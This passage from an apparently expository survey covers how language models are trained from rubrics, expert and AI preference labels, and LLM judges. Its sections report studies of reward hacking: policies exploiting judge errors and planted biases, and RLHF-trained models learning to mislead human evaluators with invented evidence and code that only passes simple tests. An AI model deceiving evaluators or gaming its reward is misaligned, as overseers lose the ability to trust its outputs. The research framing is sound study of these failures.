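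The rubrics did badly mainly because most of their criteria didn't separate the levels. Documents from two different levels got the same points on a single criterion about three-quarters of the time. Removing the deductions for mistakes made little difference.

Length complicates the result. In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the document from the higher level was also the longer one. For a follow-up, the researchers kept the excellent documents and generated new versions of the weaker ones that were longer. Twelve of the attorneys then repeated 300 of their comparisons. They had originally preferred the excellent document 70.3% of the time, but now did so only 43.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues split the preference into an effect of length, $L$, and an effect of everything else, $Q$:

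$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 43.5% to 94.2%. It may also reflect more than bias, because a longer legal document may contain more useful analysis. But if attorneys reward length for its own sake, a policy can easily learn to exploit that error by writing more.

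The prompts set the intended ranking before anyone compared the documents, so the standard of quality did not depend on either method. The experiment therefore shows which method better detects that a model was instructed to write better, but not which better recognises good legal work. The prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real documents are often strong in some respects and weak in others. The weaker documents may also have contained most of the legal points in the rubrics, in which case similar scores would have been correct. An attorney with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, but GPT-5.4 ranked excellent documents above good ones in only 69 of 100 comparisons. Some of the attorneys' apparent errors may therefore have been reasonable choices. The researchers did not train a policy on either kind of label.

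Most of the attorneys came through Snorkel AI, a data company, and the researchers valued the attorneys' time at $125 an hour. At the median time for each task, a choice costs about $4 and a rubric score about $10. At 64 answers per question, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, rubric scores from attorneys would cost about $630 per question, far more than scores from a reward model trained on a sample of their labels.

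### Choices that people don't recognise

A developer might try to catch mistakes by showing annotators their choices again and asking for reasons. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well people notice a wrong label when checked this way. Fifty Prolific workers, who were not experts, each chose the better response in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. After half of these choices, the website showed the selected response and asked for a justification. In four cases per person, it instead showed the rejected response and presented it as the participant's choice.

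Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant had chosen a response that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. The website then showed the other response, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". But justifications drew on the original response more often (34.5% of cases) than on the one swapped in (21%), and another 35.5% were too vague to trace.

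Participants missed 91% of the swaps, which shows that a plausible justification is weak evidence for a label. Having a second annotator label the same pair without seeing the first label is therefore a better check than asking the first annotator to explain it. The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because in ordinary labelling nobody swaps the responses and the software records the choice before asking for reasons. Participants also saw only one response when they wrote their justification, so they had to remember the other. Wu notes that professional annotators may behave differently.

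Wu then tested 15 language models as judges. After each choice, Wu calmly told the judge that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. When the judge's first reply gave its choice without reasons, four models accepted the claim significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false claim.

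Open pressure worked far better. When the message named the judge's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, 13 models gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. A judge that labels training data usually replies once, unchallenged, so these results matter mostly for systems in which models discuss their verdicts.

In the last experiment, Wu swapped the labels of randomly chosen pairs in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. These are the figures for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters:

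| Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy on test pairs | Test pairs ranked differently than after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Swapping 10% of the labels reversed the reward model's preference on about one test pair in nine. Its accuracy hardly changed, because corrections almost offset the new errors. A developer who looks only at accuracy would probably miss the damage.

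Wu also reports that the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, or 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B, a larger model. A smaller gap alone doesn't change which answer ranks higher, so it matters more which pairs are mislabeled. Swapping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed DeBERTa's ranking of 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest gaps. People are most likely to be inconsistent about close pairs, so tests that flip labels at random may underestimate the harm from human errors.

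Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. The model trained with half the labels swapped picked responses that the model trained on clean labels scored no higher than random ones. The corrupted model's scores for its picks still rose with the number of candidates, but this isn't evidence of better answers, because with any scorer the highest of 64 scores is usually above the highest of 8.

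### Answers that experts can't judge

A second opinion helps only if somebody can tell a good answer from a bad one in the time available. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The training made the models better at convincing these people, but not at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people judged correct rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. Although nobody had trained them to deceive, the models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try. With more time, people would probably have caught more of the errors, but developers who pay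 by the hour also limit the time for each label.

OpenAI trained CriticGPT (2024) to help annotators by pointing out mistakes in code. For training examples, contractors inserted bugs into model-written programs and described each bug as if they had just found it. On code with naturally occurring errors, annotators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model also found more bugs than paid reviewers, but it reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated flawless.

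Since then, the tasks have become harder for experts too. Dagens PS describes how Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who helps train models for the data company Surge AI, constructs problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years. He enters them into the latest version of ChatGPT and gets the answer within half an hour. An expert who already knows the solution can check the model's answer quickly. If nobody knows the solution, the expert has to follow the whole argument, unless the model can write it as a formal proof that a program can check.

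## Expert criteria applied by a model

An expert who labels answers has to read each one, and a policy in training keeps producing more. If a developer has 3,500 medical prompts, samples 16 answers to each and wants every answer checked against a dozen criteria, one pass over the prompts requires 672,000 verdicts. Physicians can't supply that many at any realistic price. But they can write the criteria into a rubric once for each prompt, and a judge model can then apply it to every answer. Instead of deciding how good an answer is, the judge decides, for example, whether it tells a parent to call a doctor.

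### From general rules to a rubric for each question

DeepMind researchers wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a 2022 dialogue model, including bans on making threats and on pretending to be human. People talked to the model and marked whether it had broken a particular rule, and a second model learned from their verdicts to predict violations in new conversations. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (2024) instead used an off-the-shelf language model to make such judgments. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes that model as checking whether a reply complies with specific safety policies, for instance whether it contains a brief apology and a refusal. The method uses only about ten such principles.

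A short list of criteria can cover how a model should refuse a request, but not what it should tell a parent whose baby has a fever. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, therefore has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of them: a reply gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. In the 3,474 conversations the paper analyses, the median rubric has 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria describe things to avoid.

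Agnoli and colleagues used these rubrics to grade AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. The researchers' coders had no clinical expertise and could not have graded 41,180 criteria by hand, so GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded them using HealthBench's standard procedure. The score therefore depends on how well GPT-4.1 interpreted the physicians' criteria.

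### Checking the judge against physicians

To test GPT-4.1 as a grader, OpenAI had physicians decide whether replies met certain criteria and compared their verdicts with the model's. It measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", where F1 combines precision and recall into one number. Macro-F1 is stricter than the plain rate of agreement. If physicians find 80% of criteria met, a judge that always answers "met" agrees with them 80% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.44.

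When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 randomly chosen examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. This small lead doesn't mean GPT-4.1 is a better clinician, since any judge that usually agrees with the majority would have such a lead. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that uses the same measure, reports an average of 0.83 for its judge.

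The test also covers only some of HealthBench's criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of training with rubrics, reports that the physicians' verdicts concern only 34 criteria. These are general and apply to many conversations, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly. The test leaves out criteria written for a single question, like the one about warfarin. It also has to be repeated for every new judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on it, compared with 0.65 for the average physician and 0.71 for GPT-4.1. On complex replies, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.45.

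### Scoring one answer

To train a policy, the developers have to combine the verdicts into a single reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that allows for negative criteria:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. An answer gets a positive criterion's weight if it meets the criterion, and a negative criterion's weight if it avoids what the criterion describes.

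Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C. The policy replies that a fever at this age can mean a serious infection. It explains how to feed the baby and how to take the temperature, recommends ibuprofen, which is unsuitable for a baby this young, and suggests calling a doctor if the fever lasts until tomorrow. An invented rubric gives this result:

| Criterion | Weight | Holds? | Credit |
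|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have the baby examined today | +10 | No | 0 of 10 |
| Explains that a fever at this age can mean a serious infection | +5 | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Advises the parent to keep feeding the baby | +3 | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Explains how to take the temperature | +2 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −8 | Yes | 0 of 8 |

The reward is 10/28, or 0.36. HealthBench subtracts the penalties and divides by the positive points, which gives (10 − 8)/20, or 0.10. The choice makes no difference for GRPO, because on any one prompt one score equals the other times a constant plus another constant, and GRPO's normalisation removes both constants. The advantages differ only if the developers set negative scores to zero.

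The answer earned more than a third of the reward even though it told the parent to wait. Without the ibuprofen, it would have earned 18/28, or 0.64, with the same advice to wait.

### Training on rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a data company, tested such rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They treat RLVR as the special case of a rubric with one criterion, which a program marks pass or fail. Expert-written rubrics were scarce, so they had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, using reference answers as a guide. The models labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They worded pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), which has the same effect as $1-g_k$ in the formula.

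The experiments tested two ways of getting a reward from a rubric. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of the criteria it meets. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on 16 answers per prompt, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini.

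Implicit aggregation did best overall, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over marks from the same judge without a rubric. Using one fixed list of generic criteria for all prompts did worse than using a rubric for each prompt. In a separate test on pairs of good and deliberately damaged medical answers, a rubric helped judges of every size pick the better answer, especially small ones.

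HealthBench also allowed a comparison with physicians' rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues used 3,500 of its prompts for training and kept 1,000 for testing:

| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
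| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer accounts for much of the gain. Showing it to the judge added 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric made without a reference answer scored only 0.3 points above a plain mark made with one, though the paper says that its weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" that mark. The 1.1-point gap between physicians' rubrics and model-written ones is too small to show that either is better. If they are equivalent, an expert might only need to supply one good answer per prompt, and a model could write the criteria.

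For the main results, GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's errors would also have scored higher on HealthBench. GPQA-Diamond has multiple-choice questions with an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence of improvement.

Rubrics can also supplement a checker. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise unsound steps, which a pass/fail reward for the final result ignores. Such a rubric could penalise an answer that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes.

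### Criteria from instructions and comments

Developers don't always need an expert to write a rubric, because many criteria are already in the prompt. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) turn each instruction into a checklist, judge the answers item by item and train the policy on the results. They find that this works better than using reward models. One reason may be that a reward model has to learn what people care about from thousands of pairs, whereas a checklist lists it for each prompt.

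*RLBFF* takes criteria from comments that people have already written. Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia started with 40,821 prompts, each with two responses and up to three comments per response. A comment might say that a response fixes the bug but that the code could use inline comments. A language model turns this into the principle "includes inline comments" with the verdict "no", and has to quote the passage that supports it. A program discards principles whose quotation doesn't match the comment.

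The researchers also dropped principles that a response met only partially, and kept the rest only if every other annotator had made a similar point. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extractions. The majority agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases, though the volunteers agreed only moderately with one another (kappa of 0.45).

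A reward model then learns to answer "Yes" or "No" given a prompt, a response and a principle, and the reward is $\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$. On JudgeBench, a test of whether models can identify the correct response, this model scored 76.3%, compared with 68.9% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. Part of the lead came from the researchers choosing a suitable principle for each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every question, the score fell to 70.9%.

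The method also trained a better policy than the Bradley–Terry model did. Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the method and to 47.5 with the Bradley–Terry model. However, the method's reward model in this experiment reasoned in text before answering and the Bradley–Terry model didn't, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from yes/no principles.

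### When the judge misapplies a criterion

A rubric reward can fail when the judge gives an answer credit for a criterion it doesn't meet. In the example of the baby with a fever, the judge might mistake "call a doctor if the fever lasts until tomorrow" for advice to have the baby examined today. The reward would then rise from 10/28 to 20/28.

Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, measured how often this happens during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 scientific prompts with model-written rubrics. In each field, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

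Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria, wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly rejected 6.8%. If the answers really met about 30% of the criteria, the false positive rate was about 15% and the false negative rate about 23%, so $J$ was about 0.6. Random errors at those rates would slow learning but not reverse it.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. The table shows this share during training, along with the medical policies' HealthBench scores, which started at 21.4%.

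| Judge and field | Agreement with panel | New credits that the panel rejected | Best HealthBench score | Final HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% | 29.3% | 27.7% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 31.9% | 31.6% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% | – | – |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | – | – |

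The 65% applies only to new credits. This share would also rise if the policy ran out of real improvements, since errors would then make up more of the new credits. But the medical policy also got worse. Its panel score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the weak judge's rewards kept rising. After step 200, it lost about a fifth of its gain on HealthBench. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in wrong credits, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

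This was hard to predict from how well the judges agreed with medical experts on a fixed set of answers. The weak judge had a macro-F1 of 76.3 out of 100 and the strong one 80.2, about the same as the panel members. As with the judges that Huang and colleagues used in mathematics, a test on ordinary answers didn't show how reliable a judge would remain when a policy was learning from it.

The researchers had a model explain 53,447 wrong credits and sorted the explanations into three types:

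- **Part of a compound criterion (36.0%).** The judge accepts one element where the criterion requires several. For example, a criterion might require the answer to send the baby to a doctor and explain why, and the judge gives credit for the referral alone.
- **Implied content (34.6%).** The judge gives credit for something the answer never states. "Small babies can become ill quickly" might count as advice to see a doctor.
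- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea or the right topic in place of the exact claim, such as a call to a pharmacist in place of an examination by a doctor.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should reduce the first type, and would also create more small items that can earn points on their own.

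Running the panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper way to tell when to stop training. They sample answers from the policy while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. It followed the panel's scores closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The same experiment showed that training with the weak judge left much unlearned. On the medical prompts, the untrained model scored 0.75 when given the rubric as instructions, about twice the best score that the model trained with the weak judge reached without the rubric.

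### Planted biases

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced one bias at a time. One judge scored each answer by the rubric. A second checked only for a chosen feature and added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had it. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular output format.

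Qwen3-4B was trained with each bias on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, and it exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It did not exploit the blessings bias in instruction following or the special-format bias on HealthBench, probably because it rarely produced those features by chance in those runs.

Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It tended to begin sooner when answers with the feature had been at least as good as the others early in training. In the two cases where it began latest, the odds of finding the feature in a good answer were only a little over half the odds in a bad one. This fits what Egashira and colleagues found for trigger phrases in arithmetic.

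The damage also varied with the bias. On HealthBench, the policy improved from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias. It reached 44.4 with a bonus for certain words and 43.2 with one for blessings, but fell to 36.1 with one for self-praise. A bonus of 0.5 is large in this set-up because the researchers counted any rubric score above 0.5 as a success. Most biases in real judges are probably weaker, and a policy might take longer to find them.

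### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a bad answer if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this in the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel compared its answers with those of the untrained model, once with the rubric and once without. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

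| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, and under 9% was on avoiding errors and other faults. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer but can't foresee every false or irrelevant statement a policy might add. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the longer answers contained more claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

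HealthBench's physicians put more weight on faults, about 22%. On HealthBench's prompts, the panel preferred the untrained model much less strongly, choosing it in 57% of the cases that had a clear winner both with and without the rubric. But the policy had trained on model-written rubrics in both comparisons, so this doesn't show that training on physicians' rubrics would have produced a better policy.

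The comparison without a rubric also used criteria. The panel's instructions were to rate conciseness, count false claims, and place a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. These instructions favour the untrained model's style, but style doesn't explain the drop in factual correctness as easily. No physicians compared the answers, and no training run was repeated.

### When easy points replace the decisive one

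*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* acknowledges that rubrics leave things out but attributes much of the damage to adding up the criteria. If a rubric has 30 criteria of equal weight, the decision to send a patient to hospital counts for one thirtieth of the reward, the same as a reminder to drink water. A policy that often gets the decision wrong can therefore make up the lost reward with reminders.

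The researchers confirmed this before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more checklist item, without explaining it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage, which is its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, and its appropriateness, which is its score on the general criteria, such as whether the referral is clear. They kept the general criteria out of training.

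| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with critical criteria tripled and filler reduced | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Summing the criteria raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both general criteria for the case, one of which penalises burying the referral in a long text. Shorter answers and different weights hardly helped. Grouping the same criteria, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

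ProRubric, the paper's own method, divides the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $\tilde w_k$ is the sum of their absolute weights, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one. In the example of the baby with a fever, the examination and the explanation of the danger could form one group, with a weight of 15, and the advice on care at home another, with a weight of 13. The answer fails the first group because it tells the parent to wait and the second because it recommends ibuprofen, so its reward falls from 0.36 to 0. Without the ibuprofen recommendation, its reward would be 13/28, or 0.46, compared with 0.64 under the sum.

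A model rewrites each group as a short description, and the judge gives one verdict on it. The description ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the answer fail the group regardless of what else it contains, such as a delay to urgent care. Without these clauses, appropriateness was 2.3 points lower. Giving one mark for the whole rubric, which had already worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, worked about as well as ProRubric in medicine without any grouping. In science, it recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with ProRubric's 7.5.

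None of these rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's 54.1. The groups' weights are still added together, so a policy can still gain by adding material, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. It is unclear how bad the long answers are. When two judge models compared answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model to ProRubric's policy in 33% of medical pairs and the other in 80%, excluding ties. For science answers from the policy trained on the sum, the figures were 1% and 90%. The result of a comparison without a rubric, which Mahmoud and colleagues also relied on, can evidently depend on which model is the judge.

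The best appropriateness score in medicine, 66.3, came from a simpler use of rubrics, which was to select answers for a model to imitate. The dataset that supplied the training rubrics includes these answers, each the best of six by rubric score. The model that imitated them scored above the untrained model on appropriateness and had about the same coverage as ProRubric. Padding has less opportunity to build up when rubrics are used to choose among six finished answers than over hundreds of rounds of reinforcement learning. But the sample answers didn't come from the policy being trained, so their source may explain part of the gain. Imitation lowered the model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2 to 59.5, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged at 65.1.

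## Preference labels written by a language model

A rubric lists what a judge should look for, but someone has to write one for every prompt. Developers can instead ask a language model which of two answers is better, perhaps with a one-sentence principle as a guide.

### How a judge produces one label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes how to get preference labels from an ordinary instruction-following model. The prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then the user's request with two answers, and finally a line such as "Preferred Response=" for the model to complete.

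Suppose a parent has asked about a six-week-old baby with a fever. Answer A says to have the baby examined today, and answer B suggests waiting until tomorrow. The instructions to the judge model might include the principle "Choose the answer that is less likely to lead to harm". The judge's next token should be A or B, and the developers can read the probability of each from the model. If "A" has a probability of 0.72 and "B" has 0.18, with the other 0.10 spread over irrelevant tokens, dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.80 and 0.20. This pair of numbers is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only which answer had the higher probability.

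Models often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, so the developers repeat the comparison with the order swapped and average the results:

| Order | Probability of "A" | Probability of "B" | Share for the examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination first | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Examination second | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Average | – | – | 0.70 |

If this judge adds 0.10 to whichever answer comes first, its verdict without that habit is 0.70, and the average recovers it exactly. The cancellation is less clean when the judge is already nearly certain, because a probability can't rise above 1. A more realistic assumption is that the first position adds a constant $p$ to the log-odds. If $q$ is the log-odds without the position effect, the averaged label is

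$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(q+p)+\sigma(q-p)\big]$$

This average is above one half whenever $q$ is positive, so a constant position effect can weaken the label but can't reverse it. With $q = 2.2$ (a probability of 0.90) and $p = 2$, the two runs give 0.985 and 0.55, which average only 0.77. *HRLAIF* (2024), a paper on making AI labels more reliable, includes the swap in its basic procedure.

This soft label affects a reward model in the same way as 70 votes out of 100 for the examination, so the best-fitting score gap is about 0.85. But the 0.7 measures one model's confidence, which may not match the share of people who would prefer that answer.

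The developers can also have the judge explain its preference first, then append the explanation to the prompt and read off the probabilities as before. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this raised agreement with human labels by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when the instructions were brief, but hardly changed agreement on dialogue when they were detailed. Adding eight worked examples lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%, and averaging the verdicts from several sampled explanations also made the labels worse.

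### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was the first major use of preference labels written by a language model. The researchers wanted a harmless assistant that would explain its objections to a harmful request instead of evading it, and they wanted to train it without any human labels for harm. They replaced those labels with a short list of written principles, called the constitution. They could then change the assistant's aims by editing the list and generating new labels, which takes far less time than collecting labels from people.

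Training had two stages. In the first, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers using a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model compared them under one of 16 principles, chosen at random. When the judge reasoned before choosing, the probabilities it gave the answers were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

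The reward model was trained on 182,831 of these comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowd workers found the final policy less harmful than earlier models trained on human labels for harm, and about as helpful. However, the policy had also been through the rewriting stage, so the experiment doesn't show how AI labels compare with human labels when everything else is equal.

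### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues at Google compared human and language-model labels for training policies to summarise Reddit posts, give helpful replies and give harmless ones. They used public datasets in which hired annotators had compared pairs of answers. For each task, they trained one reward model on the annotators' labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 L, a large Google model. They used these reward models to train the policies, which were versions of the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. Three human raters then ranked each set of the policies' answers.

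In the table, the starting model is the policy before reinforcement learning. The figures in brackets are estimates of the result if both answers had been equally long.

| How often raters preferred | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI-label policy over the starting model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human-label policy over the starting model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI-label policy over the human-label policy | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

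Neither source of labels had a clear advantage on these two tasks. For harmless dialogue, raters considered 88% of replies harmless after training on AI labels, compared with 76% for human labels and 64% for the starting model. For both kinds of label, length explains more than half of the gain on summaries. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained policies wrote about 160 characters on average, compared with 132 for the starting model. On a fourth dataset, neither policy improved meaningfully after the researchers corrected for length.

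The AI labels did this well even though the reward models trained on them predicted human choices less accurately. On summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels had an accuracy of 74.2% on held-out human labels, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. Of two sets of AI labels, the one that produced the better policy also produced the less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%). In these comparisons, accuracy on a fixed set of pairs was a poor guide to the outcome, as it was for the judges in mathematics.

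Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Their result concerns annotators' labels for short, everyday texts, so it doesn't show that a language model could replace physicians or attorneys as labelers. They recommend trained human experts as the standard in medicine and law.

### Labels or a better teacher?

PaLM 2 L was much larger than the policy, so its labels may have helped mainly by passing on a stronger model's knowledge. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Many open models had first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on labels from the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues found that nearly all the improvement from the labels came from the gap in strength between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. A model trained only to imitate GPT-4's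 answers did better than models that had gone through both stages. The gains from labels also varied a lot with the base model, the judge and the method of evaluation.

Developers with access to a strong model may therefore do better to have it write answers than compare answers from another source. However, the evidence is weakened because GPT-4 also judged the results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instructions, and it may favour policies that imitate its own style.

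Lee and colleagues have a partial reply. In one experiment, they skipped the reward model and had the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, so the labels can't have passed on a stronger model's knowledge. Raters still preferred the trained policy to the starting policy 66% of the time. The next section covers other problems that arise when a policy labels its own answers over several rounds.

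But Lee and colleagues never trained a policy to imitate PaLM 2 L's own answers, so Sharma's objection could still apply to their main comparison. Later results conflict. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiments, training on a judge's marks produced a better policy than imitating expert answers, while in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, imitating well-chosen answers led to the most appropriate medical advice. Imitation also requires a teacher that is better than the policy, and no such teacher exists for the strongest models.

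### Judges in current training

Large laboratories now combine language-model judges with the other sources of labels. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes rewards for general requests that come from rules, a judge with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses rule-based rewards for reasoning and, for general tasks, a judge with a separate rubric for each prompt.

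Written principles have also become longer. In deliberative alignment, a 2024 method, OpenAI gives a judge model the relevant safety policy and has it score answers from the model being trained. The judge doesn't see that model's reasoning, so that training won't reward reasoning written to raise the score. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude replaced the short list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons for them. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible answers, but the announcement gives no figures for the rankings' accuracy.

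### How often judges agree with people

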